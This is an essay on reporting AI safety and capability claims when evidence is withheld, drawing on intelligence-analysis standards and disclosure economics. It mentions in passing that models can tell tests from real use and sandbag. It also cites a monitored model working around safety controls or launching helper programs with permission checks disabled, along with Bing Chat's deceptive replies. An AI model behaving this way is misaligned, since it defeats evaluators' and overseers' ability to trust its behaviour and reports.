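# How AI developers can report safety and capability findings when the evidence is withheld

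## Why evidence is withheld and what a bare claim can show

AI developers regularly publish claims about what their models can do and how dangerous they are, but often withhold the evidence. A developer may announce that its model finds serious flaws in widely used software without listing the flaws, or that a model gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon without publishing the questions its testers asked. Readers then have only the developer's word for the conclusion. Intelligence agencies have also had to withhold evidence for decades, because publishing it would often expose the person or device that supplied it. They have written rules for reporting conclusions from secret sources, and they have also got some of those conclusions badly wrong.

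### The documents and their readers

Most of these statements appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that companies use "model card", an older name, for much the same thing. Publishing test results this way is now common, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and laws in the European Union and California require developers to share some information about risk.

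A risk report is rarer and more ambitious. It is a developer's argued assessment of the danger its models pose, often with a public version and a fuller private one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rulebook of the company that makes the Claude models, commits the company to producing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models publicly available at the time, plus some that only staff use. It must give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Company specialists draft the report, and at least 200 employees see the full text, while the public gets a copy with some passages redacted. The first such report, from February 2026, has an appendix titled only "Appendix redacted".

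Developers' safety and capability reports are read by the public, regulators, rival developers, and specialist evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in common software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected systems. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) treats this disclosure as the paradigm case of a message with two audiences, because defenders learned that they had flaws to fix and competitors learned that someone had built a model that could find them. Developers withhold a good deal because anything they publish for one group also reaches the others.

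Intelligence analysts turn secret and open information into written judgments for decision-makers such as presidents, ministers and generals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, describes the job as informing decisions without recommending policy. Its directive on analytic standards, which dates from 2007 (the current revision is from 2015), sets nine "tradecraft" standards for analysts. They must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate what the sources reported from their own assumptions, and explain any change from an earlier judgment. They must also express their uncertainty, and the agencies treat likelihood and confidence separately when doing so. Most readers of an assessment never see the raw reports, so the assessment has to include information about the evidence behind it.

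### Reasons for keeping evidence back

The most obvious reason to withhold evidence is that publishing it could be dangerous. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers have to try to get that help, and the record of a successful attempt is a set of instructions. Those instructions become only slightly safer to publish as time passes.

Unpatched software flaws are hazardous too, but only until someone fixes them. Anthropic reported the details of the Mythos Preview findings through coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling a program's maintainers before the public. In December 2026, US officials urged a faster change of cryptographic methods because of discoveries that were still unpublished. When the danger is temporary, the secrecy can be too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes this idea in its ladder of disclosure levels. At one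 level, researchers register that they are withholding something and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

Trade secrets are different because keeping them benefits the company and mostly does not benefit the public. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to protect "technical details of our models and training methodologies" and other confidential business information. This reason is legitimate, since a rival could copy a training method from a detailed enough account of the safety tests. But it is also the reason outsiders have most cause to suspect, because it is broad enough to cover information that is merely embarrassing.

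Another reason to withhold test questions is to keep the test reliable. A model that has seen the questions during training can score well from memory, which practitioners call contamination. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), points out that the more test prompts are public, the harder it is to establish that nobody trained a model on them. A secret test can therefore give a more trustworthy score, but fewer people can check it.

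Finally, a government may ask or order a developer to withhold information. Anthropic's policy lists export controls and national security restrictions among its grounds for redaction, and in these cases a developer may want to publish but be unable to. Governments can also prevent outsiders from checking what a developer has published. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, recounts how a US export-control directive in 2026 barred foreign nationals from those two models, and how Anthropic complied by shutting them down for every user. The system card stayed public, but for a time outsiders could not compare it with the models.

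A developer may withhold a single paragraph for several of these reasons, and the reader may never learn which one was decisive. Anthropic commits to marking every redaction in the public version and giving a brief justification, "though in many cases this will necessarily be very high-level".

The reasons for withholding evidence apply most strongly to the most serious claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call this pattern an "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Researchers who report an ordinary image-recognition result usually supply code, data and a fixed test set. A developer reporting that outside testers found no dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons typically supplies a paragraph, without the test protocol or the reasoning behind the danger threshold. The four Oxford researchers want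 claims limited to what reviewable evidence can support. If not even a confidential reviewer may see the evidence, a paper could mention the finding as background but could not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. This rule is strict but sensible for a scientific conference. People outside the conference still have to decide what to believe in the meantime, and a bare claim is usually of some use to them.

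### What an announcement is worth

An outsider who accepts a bare claim relies on three separate assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that the evidence exists, that it supports the claim, and that the developer did not select it from a larger body of evidence that supports a different conclusion.

Outright invention is probably the least common failure, if only because so many employees would know. A more practical worry is that the evidence may not support the claim. Simula's reviewers found that several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card depended on internal test set-ups that outsiders could not reproduce. They also found a worrying result beneath a reassuring headline. British government testers had measured Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers could object to the headline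 only because Anthropic had included this figure in the card. Developers can also misread their own evidence in good faith because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues stress, current models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Selection is the hardest of these failures to catch, because every published statement may be true. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft never published a report on Bing Chat, which startled users with deceptive and aggressive replies in February 2023. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later case. Anthropic used a Claude model as a reviewer for its August 2026 risk report, and the review criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that it ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its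 makers intend). Outsiders know that the redaction matters only because Anthropic published this criticism.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, puts a number on how far an announcement should move a reader. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose that before hearing anything an outsider gives a claim a 20% chance of being true. Suppose too that the developer would announce it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Then:

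P(true, given the announcement) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Among a hundred such developers, twenty might have a true claim and eighty a false one. If sixteen from each group announce their claim, half of the thirty-two announcements are true.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The announcement is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8 against 0.2). This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives even odds, or 50%. If an independent reviewer who confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones then confirms this claim, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%.

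The result depends mostly on the 0.2, the chance that this developer would have made the announcement even if the claim were false. If it would announce a false claim as readily as a true one, the ratio is 1 and the outsider's confidence stays at 20%. If it would announce a false claim only one time in fifty, the ratio is 40 and the announcement alone raises the outsider's confidence to about 91%, slightly higher than the original announcement and the reviewer together did.

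Multiplying the odds by 9 is valid only if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the developer's. If there is an even chance that the reviewer just accepted the developer's own summary, the reviewer confirms 95% of the true claims that developers announce and 55% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio then falls from 9 to about 1.7, and the outsider's confidence in the claim ends at 63% instead of 90%. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying lowers that confidence to 83%. Five organisations that only repeat one company's figures add no evidence to the first announcement.

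Selective publication also weakens a bare claim. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test nine times in ten and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. If the developer runs the test once and would publish the result either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the model being safe. If the developer instead runs ten independent versions of the test and publishes one pass, in exactly the same words, the ratio drops to roughly 1.5, because a safe model will almost always pass at least one version and an unsafe model will do so with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

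### Talk that costs nothing

How often a developer would announce something false depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Economists have studied how such incentives affect what people report for over forty years. They call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the two sides' interests differ somewhat, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in.

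Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. Readers can't trust exact reports, because if they did, the developer would always add 0.1. They can trust a report limited to two words, "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above. Readers assume the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. Developers below 0.3 prefer "low" and those above it prefer "high". If the developer wants to be overrated by 0.25 or more, readers can't trust even the two-word report.

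MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) shows that when a sender wants the same decision whatever the truth, its message carries no information in any equilibrium. A company that wants to release its model whether or not it is safe, and faces no penalty for being wrong, therefore tells readers nothing by calling the model safe. Real developers are rarely at this extreme, because a disaster would hurt them too, which gives them some interest in common with the public. It is therefore reasonable to believe a broad statement from them while discounting a finely graded one.

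### Reading silence

If developers can withhold safety findings but cannot lie about them, readers can treat silence as bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied this kind of disclosure in 1981, and *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) explains the reasoning. Suppose developers hold verifiable safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and readers assume any silent developer has the average score, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then does better by publishing. The average among the silent developers falls to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 publishes too, and this repeats until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing.

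This argument fails when disclosure itself harms the developer, as Verrecchia showed in 1983, so a redaction by an AI developer is not necessarily an admission of bad results. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.2 on the same scale. A developer with a score of 0.4 then nets 0.2 by publishing, the same as readers would credit it with if it stayed silent, because a silent group spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 averages 0.2. Every developer below 0.4 therefore stays quiet, whether its score is mediocre or bad. Hazards and trade secrets make disclosure harmful in this way.

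Silence about dangerous capabilities may come disproportionately from the developers with the most capable models, which would reverse the usual interpretation of silence. In Ding's model, laboratories hold verified evidence of a danger but fear that a warning will spur a rival to speed up. Those furthest ahead have the most to lose, so they keep quiet more often. In one numerical illustration, 18% of the advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the others.

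The argument also fails when readers cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. In the safety-score example, if publishing is now free and readers think there is an even chance that a developer never ran the test, they will assume a score of about 0.41 for any developer that says nothing. A developer that scored lower can then hide among those that never ran the test. Anthropic's promise to mark each redaction removes some of this cover by showing readers where something has been withheld, but it does not reveal a test that a developer ran and never mentioned.

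Readers in these models also draw better inferences from silence than most people do. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which volunteers played the disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of system cards seldom get that feedback, because withheld results seldom become public.

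### Making a claim expensive

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies the case between senders who cannot lie and senders who can lie without consequence. Its senders can lie, but they are discouraged by penalties if later checks expose them, the work of falsifying records, or a plain dislike of lying. In the model, nearly everyone exaggerates and readers discount every claim accordingly, so a sender who states the plain truth comes off badly. As these deterrents grow stronger, the exaggeration shrinks, and in the limit senders come close to telling the truth. A real prospect of audit and punishment therefore lowers the 0.2 in the earlier example.

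Kartik likens this to Michael Spence's account of education, the classic example of a costly signal. Such a signal is persuasive when it would cost more to someone whose claim was false. Expense alone is not enough. Anthropic gave up sales when it kept Mythos Preview from general release, but it would also have given up sales, though probably fewer, by holding back a harmless model. Handing details of the flaws to the people who maintain the software is better evidence, because a bluffing company would have had nothing to hand over and the maintainers would have noticed. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The charge is relevant because, if a frightening announcement attracts customers and investors, the company may gain more than it loses by making it.

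Ding reaches a similar conclusion by algebra. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, then its willingness to warn despite what it gives up shows that the warning does more good by helping defence than harm by speeding up the race. Outside rewards such as publicity or a subsidy weaken this inference. In the numerical example, a large enough reward turns a fall of 0.024 percentage points in the chance of an accident into a rise of 0.077 points. The theorem also assumes that a warning comes with proof of the hazard, which a bare claim lacks.

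### Two trades compared

A developer judges its own product and profits from a favourable verdict. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide both whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and an oversight trust receive the report afterwards. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. An intelligence agency usually assesses something outside itself, such as a foreign army or a weapons programme. It may also be biased, mainly towards pleasing the leaders it serves, and ODNI has an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints of political pressure. But an outsider can guess the direction of a developer's likely bias far more easily than an agency's.

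An intelligence agency writes mainly for its government, which can request the underlying reports and question the analysts who used them. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also evaluates hundreds of finished assessments against its standards and interviews senior customers. A member of the public reading a system card can do none of this, so the same careful wording protects them less.

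AI developers have an advantage over intelligence agencies because anyone who has the model, the questions and the scoring rules can run a safety test again, whereas a second agency cannot go back and intercept a past telephone call. A developer that cannot publish its evidence can therefore often still let someone else try to reproduce it.

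## Stating likelihood and confidence separately

A reader who cannot check the evidence for a claim has to rely on its wording, which even colleagues can interpret differently. In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint written judgment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, whose board had worked on the text, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the other man, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower.

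In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's journal, Kent recalled that he then put the same question to the rest of the board. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, even though they had gone over the sentence together and thought they agreed on it. A follow-up estimate later in 1951 still used the phrase.

### From Kent's chart to the official scales

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to fix the problem with a chart. They first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but this implied finer distinctions than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers instead and defined five levels: "almost certain" for about 93%, "probable" for 75%, "chances about even" for 50%, "probably not" for 30% and "almost certainly not" for 7%. Each level had a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points.

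Kent reserved the word "possible" for things that were neither certain nor ruled out, when nobody could estimate the odds. He compared it to a horse race in which any of ten horses might win, including one with three legs. It is true that the three-legged horse could win, but a bettor wants to know the odds. Kent therefore banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility", which suggest odds without stating any. He disliked "apparently", "suggests" and an unqualified "reportedly" for a similar reason: they let writers avoid taking responsibility for a judgment.

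Kent also noticed that writers combine hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. But writers add "we believe" only out of modesty, so Kent thought readers should ignore it and take "likely" as the estimate.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the CIA's later introduction to his essay records that his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

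The US and British governments have since adopted charts much like his. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), lists seven bands of likelihood, offers two sets of terms for them and discourages analysts from mixing the sets. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s. Analysts across the British agencies now use an updated version.

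 The current British version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US directive | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
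| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American bands share endpoints, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which discourages arguments over whether a chance is 20% or 21% but leaves some values, including exactly 50%, without a term. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Kent would have rejected the phrase "realistic possibility", although the British scale does define it with numbers.

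Both scales are poorly suited to catastrophes. The American one goes no lower than 1%, and the lowest British band covers everything from 5% down to one in a billion. Someone reading that a model has "almost no chance" of causing mass deaths would want a more precise figure, because few people would accept a 5% risk but many might accept a risk of one in a million.

The uncertainty from wide bands also multiplies when an argument has several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and a developer calls each failure "very unlikely" in the American sense. If each has a 5% chance of failing, all three fail about once in 8,000 cases. If each has a 20% chance, all three fail about once in 125. The phrase covers a 64-fold range of risk. Developers who argue from multiple safeguards therefore need to give a number for each one, or at least an order of magnitude for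 the combined risk.

### How readers interpret the words

A published scale helps only if readers use it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also defines terms such as "very likely" by numerical ranges. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) reports how 25 samples of people, across 24 countries and 17 languages, understood these terms. People read them as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the official meaning and made the terms easier to tell apart.

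Bonnie Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test of the American intelligence scale in 2019, with 924 participants online. Some saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could open the full table in a new window or see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a control group had no guide. Only the brackets made a substantial difference. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 66% of the time with brackets, compared with 32% in the control group. So a glossary at the back of a system card would probably do little good, and even with brackets, about a third of interpretations fell outside the official range.

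In their 2021 review *Words or Numbers?*, Mandeep Dhami and David Mandel argued that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words to express likelihood, because training can reduce the problems with numbers, such as readers' poor grasp of them, whereas words are inherently vague. The UK government instead prefers words to figures such as 55% because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and an exact figure could make them look more precise than they are.

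In 2017, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser used survey experiments on national security professionals to test a version of the worry that numbers give decision-makers false certainty. People who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than people who saw words, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers gave them false certainty. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest estimators. The risk of overconfidence therefore seems greater for the people who produce the numbers than for those who read them. This is a reason for developers to publish ranges, train the staff who set them, and check those staff's past estimates.

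Ranges also suit the developer's incentives, since a claim that outsiders cannot verify is believable only when it is broad. Outsiders should give little weight to the difference between a developer's estimate of 8% and one of 11%.

### What a confidence level adds

Two estimates of the same likelihood can deserve very different treatment. Suppose testers break one safeguard in 2 of 20 attempts and another in 200 of 2,000. The measured failure rate is 10% for both. If twenty more attempts on each produce six failures, the first rate doubles to 20% (8 in 40), while the second barely moves, to 10.2% (206 in 2,020). Reporting only "10%" hides this difference. A confidence level should show it by rating the soundness of a judgment's basis as low, moderate or high.

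ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We judge with high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, and a hurried reader may think "high" describes the likelihood of an attack. Analysts must also explain the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information, gaps in knowledge or the nature of the question, and how the judgment depends on their assumptions. Where appropriate, they should name indicators, which are observable developments that would change the uncertainty.

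The rule followed decades of inconsistent practice. This history comes from a National Intelligence University paper that ODNI released in 2024 but that uses information only up to April 2019. In the 1950s, analysts attached confidence to estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures, much as a statistician gives a margin of error. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the chance that a judgment was valid and letters for confidence in the source material, then dropped the system. Confidence levels became more common in the early 2000s without clear criteria, and the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons contained them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of whether analysts expressed their uncertainty properly.

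The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the term. Most agencies adopted the same three ratings but disagreed about the criteria for each. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was planting false evidence. Senior readers complained, and in 2013 a deputy director ordered that the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's products put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. The 2015 directive extended this requirement to all products that use confidence levels. According to the National Intelligence University paper, the confusion continued, and years of revised guidance "failed to unequivocally define confidence levels".

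Likelihood and confidence are hard to separate partly because they are not independent. The same paper gives two invented forecasts about Sylvania invading Freedonia. It makes sense to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade, but not to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty. An analyst with poor sources should already have moved the estimate away from the extremes, or back towards how often such things usually happen. The confidence level therefore has to express something other than how likely the event is.

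Readers also confuse likelihood with confidence. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel reported two experiments in 2023, with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Lower confidence ratings affected participants' probability estimates more than the range of probabilities they thought plausible. If participants had understood the ratings properly, lower confidence would mainly have widened that range. Analysts made this mistake as consistently as everyone else, which suggests that stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences will not be enough to prevent it.

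In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed splitting confidence into how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable people could differ about the estimate, and how much new information could change it. National security professionals in their experiments responded differently to each component, and inexperienced forecasters could distinguish between them.

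For someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence, the most useful thing to know is how far that evidence could move the estimate, which a label like "moderate confidence" doesn't specify. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a serious safety failure at 5% and would delay a release if it rose above 10%. Another month of testing might have a one in six chance of raising the estimate to 25% and a five in six chance of lowering it to 1%. The average is still 5%, as it must be if the current estimate is sound, but the tests are worth waiting for because they could change the decision. If the same month could only move the estimate to 4% or 6%, the developer would learn a little but make the same decision either way.

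Should developers borrow confidence levels at all? The National Intelligence University paper sets out four options for the agencies: keep the ratings and improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it, or do nothing. The existing ratings are familiar, and common criteria might reduce an apparent habit of choosing "moderate" for most products. But better guidance would help only if the underlying idea is sound, and the history the paper recounts gives some reason to doubt that. Rebuilding the concept would mean working out how a statistical tool can rate judgments that have no statistics behind them. Critics who would drop the ratings say they give a false sense of precision and belong only in statistics.

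British practice is closest to a rebuilt version. Analysts rate the information behind a judgment, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then state what uncertainty remains, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, they should also explain any probability language that departs from the yardstick.

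When an AI developer withholds its evidence, the reasons for a confidence rating are more useful than the rating itself. Outsiders cannot see the tests or judge what the people who chose "moderate" meant by it. But it helps them to know that the testers used an old version of the model, or that one more study could triple the estimate. There is no harm in using the rating as a heading for those reasons, but it is close to useless without them.

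### Risk wording in system cards

Kent distinguished three kinds of statement in a briefing on aerial photographs. He treated the length of a runway as near enough a fact, the claim that the airfield was military as a judgment about something knowable, and a forecast that its owners would extend it as an estimate of something they might not have decided yet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that the company described on September 1, contains all three kinds. Its scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks are measurements. Whether the model can replace a scarce weapons specialist is a matter of judgment, because the question has an answer but no test settles it directly. Whether anyone will use the model to cause a catastrophe can only be estimated, because it depends partly on people who may not have decided yet.

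The wording gets vaguer as the questions get harder. Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons, given its safeguards, at "low, but still not negligible". It put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low". The summaries of these findings don't give a probability for "low" or "very low", or a period over which the risk applies. The risk over a model's whole working life could be several times the risk per year, and the risk from all the models a company runs could be several times the risk from one.

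Anthropic explained the change from "very low" to "low" by its "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. This could mean that the likelihood had risen or that Anthropic was less confident in an unchanged estimate. It may well be both, because doubt about a safety argument can itself raise the estimated risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the company understands its model's behaviour and 1 in 1,000 if it does not. If the company is 95% sure that it understands the model, the overall chance is about 6 in 100,000. If the incidents reduce that to 80%, the chance rises to about 21 in 100,000, although nobody has found the model to be more dangerous. Anthropic could have made its meaning clear by stating the old and new likelihoods and then the reason for the change.

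Other phrases in the card report the result of a search. Anthropic had "not found evidence" of a critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, and its monitoring had found no cases of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the company looked. If an attack works 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, and if it works 10% of the time, 30 attempts will all fail about 4% of the time. So 300 failed attempts are about as strong evidence against a 1% success rate as 30 are against a 10% rate, and a company could report either result as "no evidence".

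"Cannot rule out" is weaker still. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold for weapons. Two months later, OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would take precautions anyway. Both decisions were sensible, but neither phrase gave odds. Kent reserved "possible" for such cases, where the writer wants people to prepare for something but will not estimate its likelihood. That is acceptable when the likelihood can't be estimated, but a developer with months of test results presumably has some idea whether it is 2% or 40%.

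Anthropic gave figures for things it could count. Its monitoring found the model working around safety controls, or in very rare cases launching helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This frequency is useful, but readers can infer little from it about the chance of a disaster. At that rate, a model that produces a billion completions could show such behaviour in up to 100,000 of them.

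The card's finding on novel weapons could usefully be rewritten in the form that intelligence analysts use. Anthropic wrote that it had "determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross" the CB-2 threshold, at which a model could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. In the executive summary, Anthropic adds that it holds this judgment "with some uncertainty", but does not say how much. The example below uses Anthropic's test results, with an illustrative likelihood, confidence level and triggers.

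> Mythos 5.1 is very unlikely (5–20%) to be able to replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. We have moderate confidence in the basis for this estimate. No expert tester has rated a model's help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist, and testers found that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas. However, two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert while a third found it useless, and most testing used an earlier version. We would raise the estimate above 20% if two experts independently gave the model the top rating, or if generalists using it matched specialists in two further exercises.

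The last trigger is closer to being met than the original wording suggests. Anthropic had already run one such exercise on a harmless problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five teams took part, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the three generalist teams, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's other weaknesses, such as poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch, and it restricted access to some biology capabilities anyway. If a trigger were published, readers of the next system card could check whether the generalists had caught up and whether the company had changed its estimate, without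 seeing any hazardous answers.

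## Describing evidence that cannot be shown

Many of the reasons for a confidence level concern the sources, which intelligence analysts describe without identifying. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206, or ICD 206) sets the US rules for these descriptions. A source descriptor briefly describes one source's access, reliability and motives, and the age of its information, without revealing the source. A source summary statement is a paragraph that assesses all the evidence behind a judgment and identifies the most important parts.

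### What analysts tell readers about a source

A descriptor might read, "an official who attended the meeting, has reported accurately for six years and dislikes the minister; the information is from last March". Each part affects how far a reader should trust the report. Someone who attended the meeting is a better source than someone who heard about it later. Disliking the minister gives the official a reason to exaggerate, and the minister may have changed the plan since March.

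ODNI also tells analysts to consider a source's expertise, how complete its information is, and whether an adversary has hidden the truth or planted a falsehood ("denial and deception"). The case of the Iraqi informant code-named Curveball is the best-known warning against neglecting these questions. AI evaluators face a similar problem when models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests.

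Analysts must take a secret source's descriptor from the original report. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. This helps prevent a source from sounding better with each summary. A developer that summarises an outside laboratory's study in a system card could follow the same rule.

ODNI requires descriptors but only "strongly" encourages summary statements, which matter most when the sources are numerous or complicated. A summary statement should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and where sources support or contradict each other. If a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, the agency must reissue the assessment with it within 30 days. The same deadline would be reasonable for a developer that finishes its tests just before a release and needs more time to describe its evidence.

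Intelligence agencies remove the sourcing information from an assessment before they publish it, but they should keep a suitably modified form of it in copies for officials with lower security clearance. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) also asks for "tearlines", which are reduced versions at the lowest classification that still protects the sources. Developers should model their reports on these intermediate versions, because the agencies' public documents omit the sourcing information that outsiders need.

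Analysts must also distinguish the information they have from the assumptions they make and the judgments they reach. An AI developer's information might be that 3 of 30 novices completed a harmless laboratory task with a model's help. The developer might assume that this task is about as hard as making a weapon, and so judge that the model gives novices little help. If the task is much harder than making a weapon, the judgment fails even though the count was right. ODNI requires analysts to state any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap, and to explain what follows if the assumption is wrong.

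### Grading sources with letters and numbers

Many armed forces use a quicker method, known as the Admiralty Code or the NATO system. It dates from British naval intelligence in the Second World War. Someone grades the source with a letter and the information with a number, so a report might be marked B2. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives the labels for the US Army's version.

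| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The two grades are meant to be independent, because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a liar can tell the truth. In practice, people tend to merge them. Samet describes an army field exercise from the 1960s in which fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and number of matching rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2, so the grades did little to help a reader choose between reports. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the school's answer about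 15% of the time for reliability and 49% for accuracy, and a step-by-step decision chart didn't help.

In his own study of how readers interpret the grades, Samet asked 37 army captains to compare pairs of graded reports and to assign probabilities to the grades. About a quarter treated reliability and accuracy as independent, while the rest assumed they were correlated. Each captain's probabilities were fairly consistent, but they varied widely between captains. Samet had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the real spread was probably wider.

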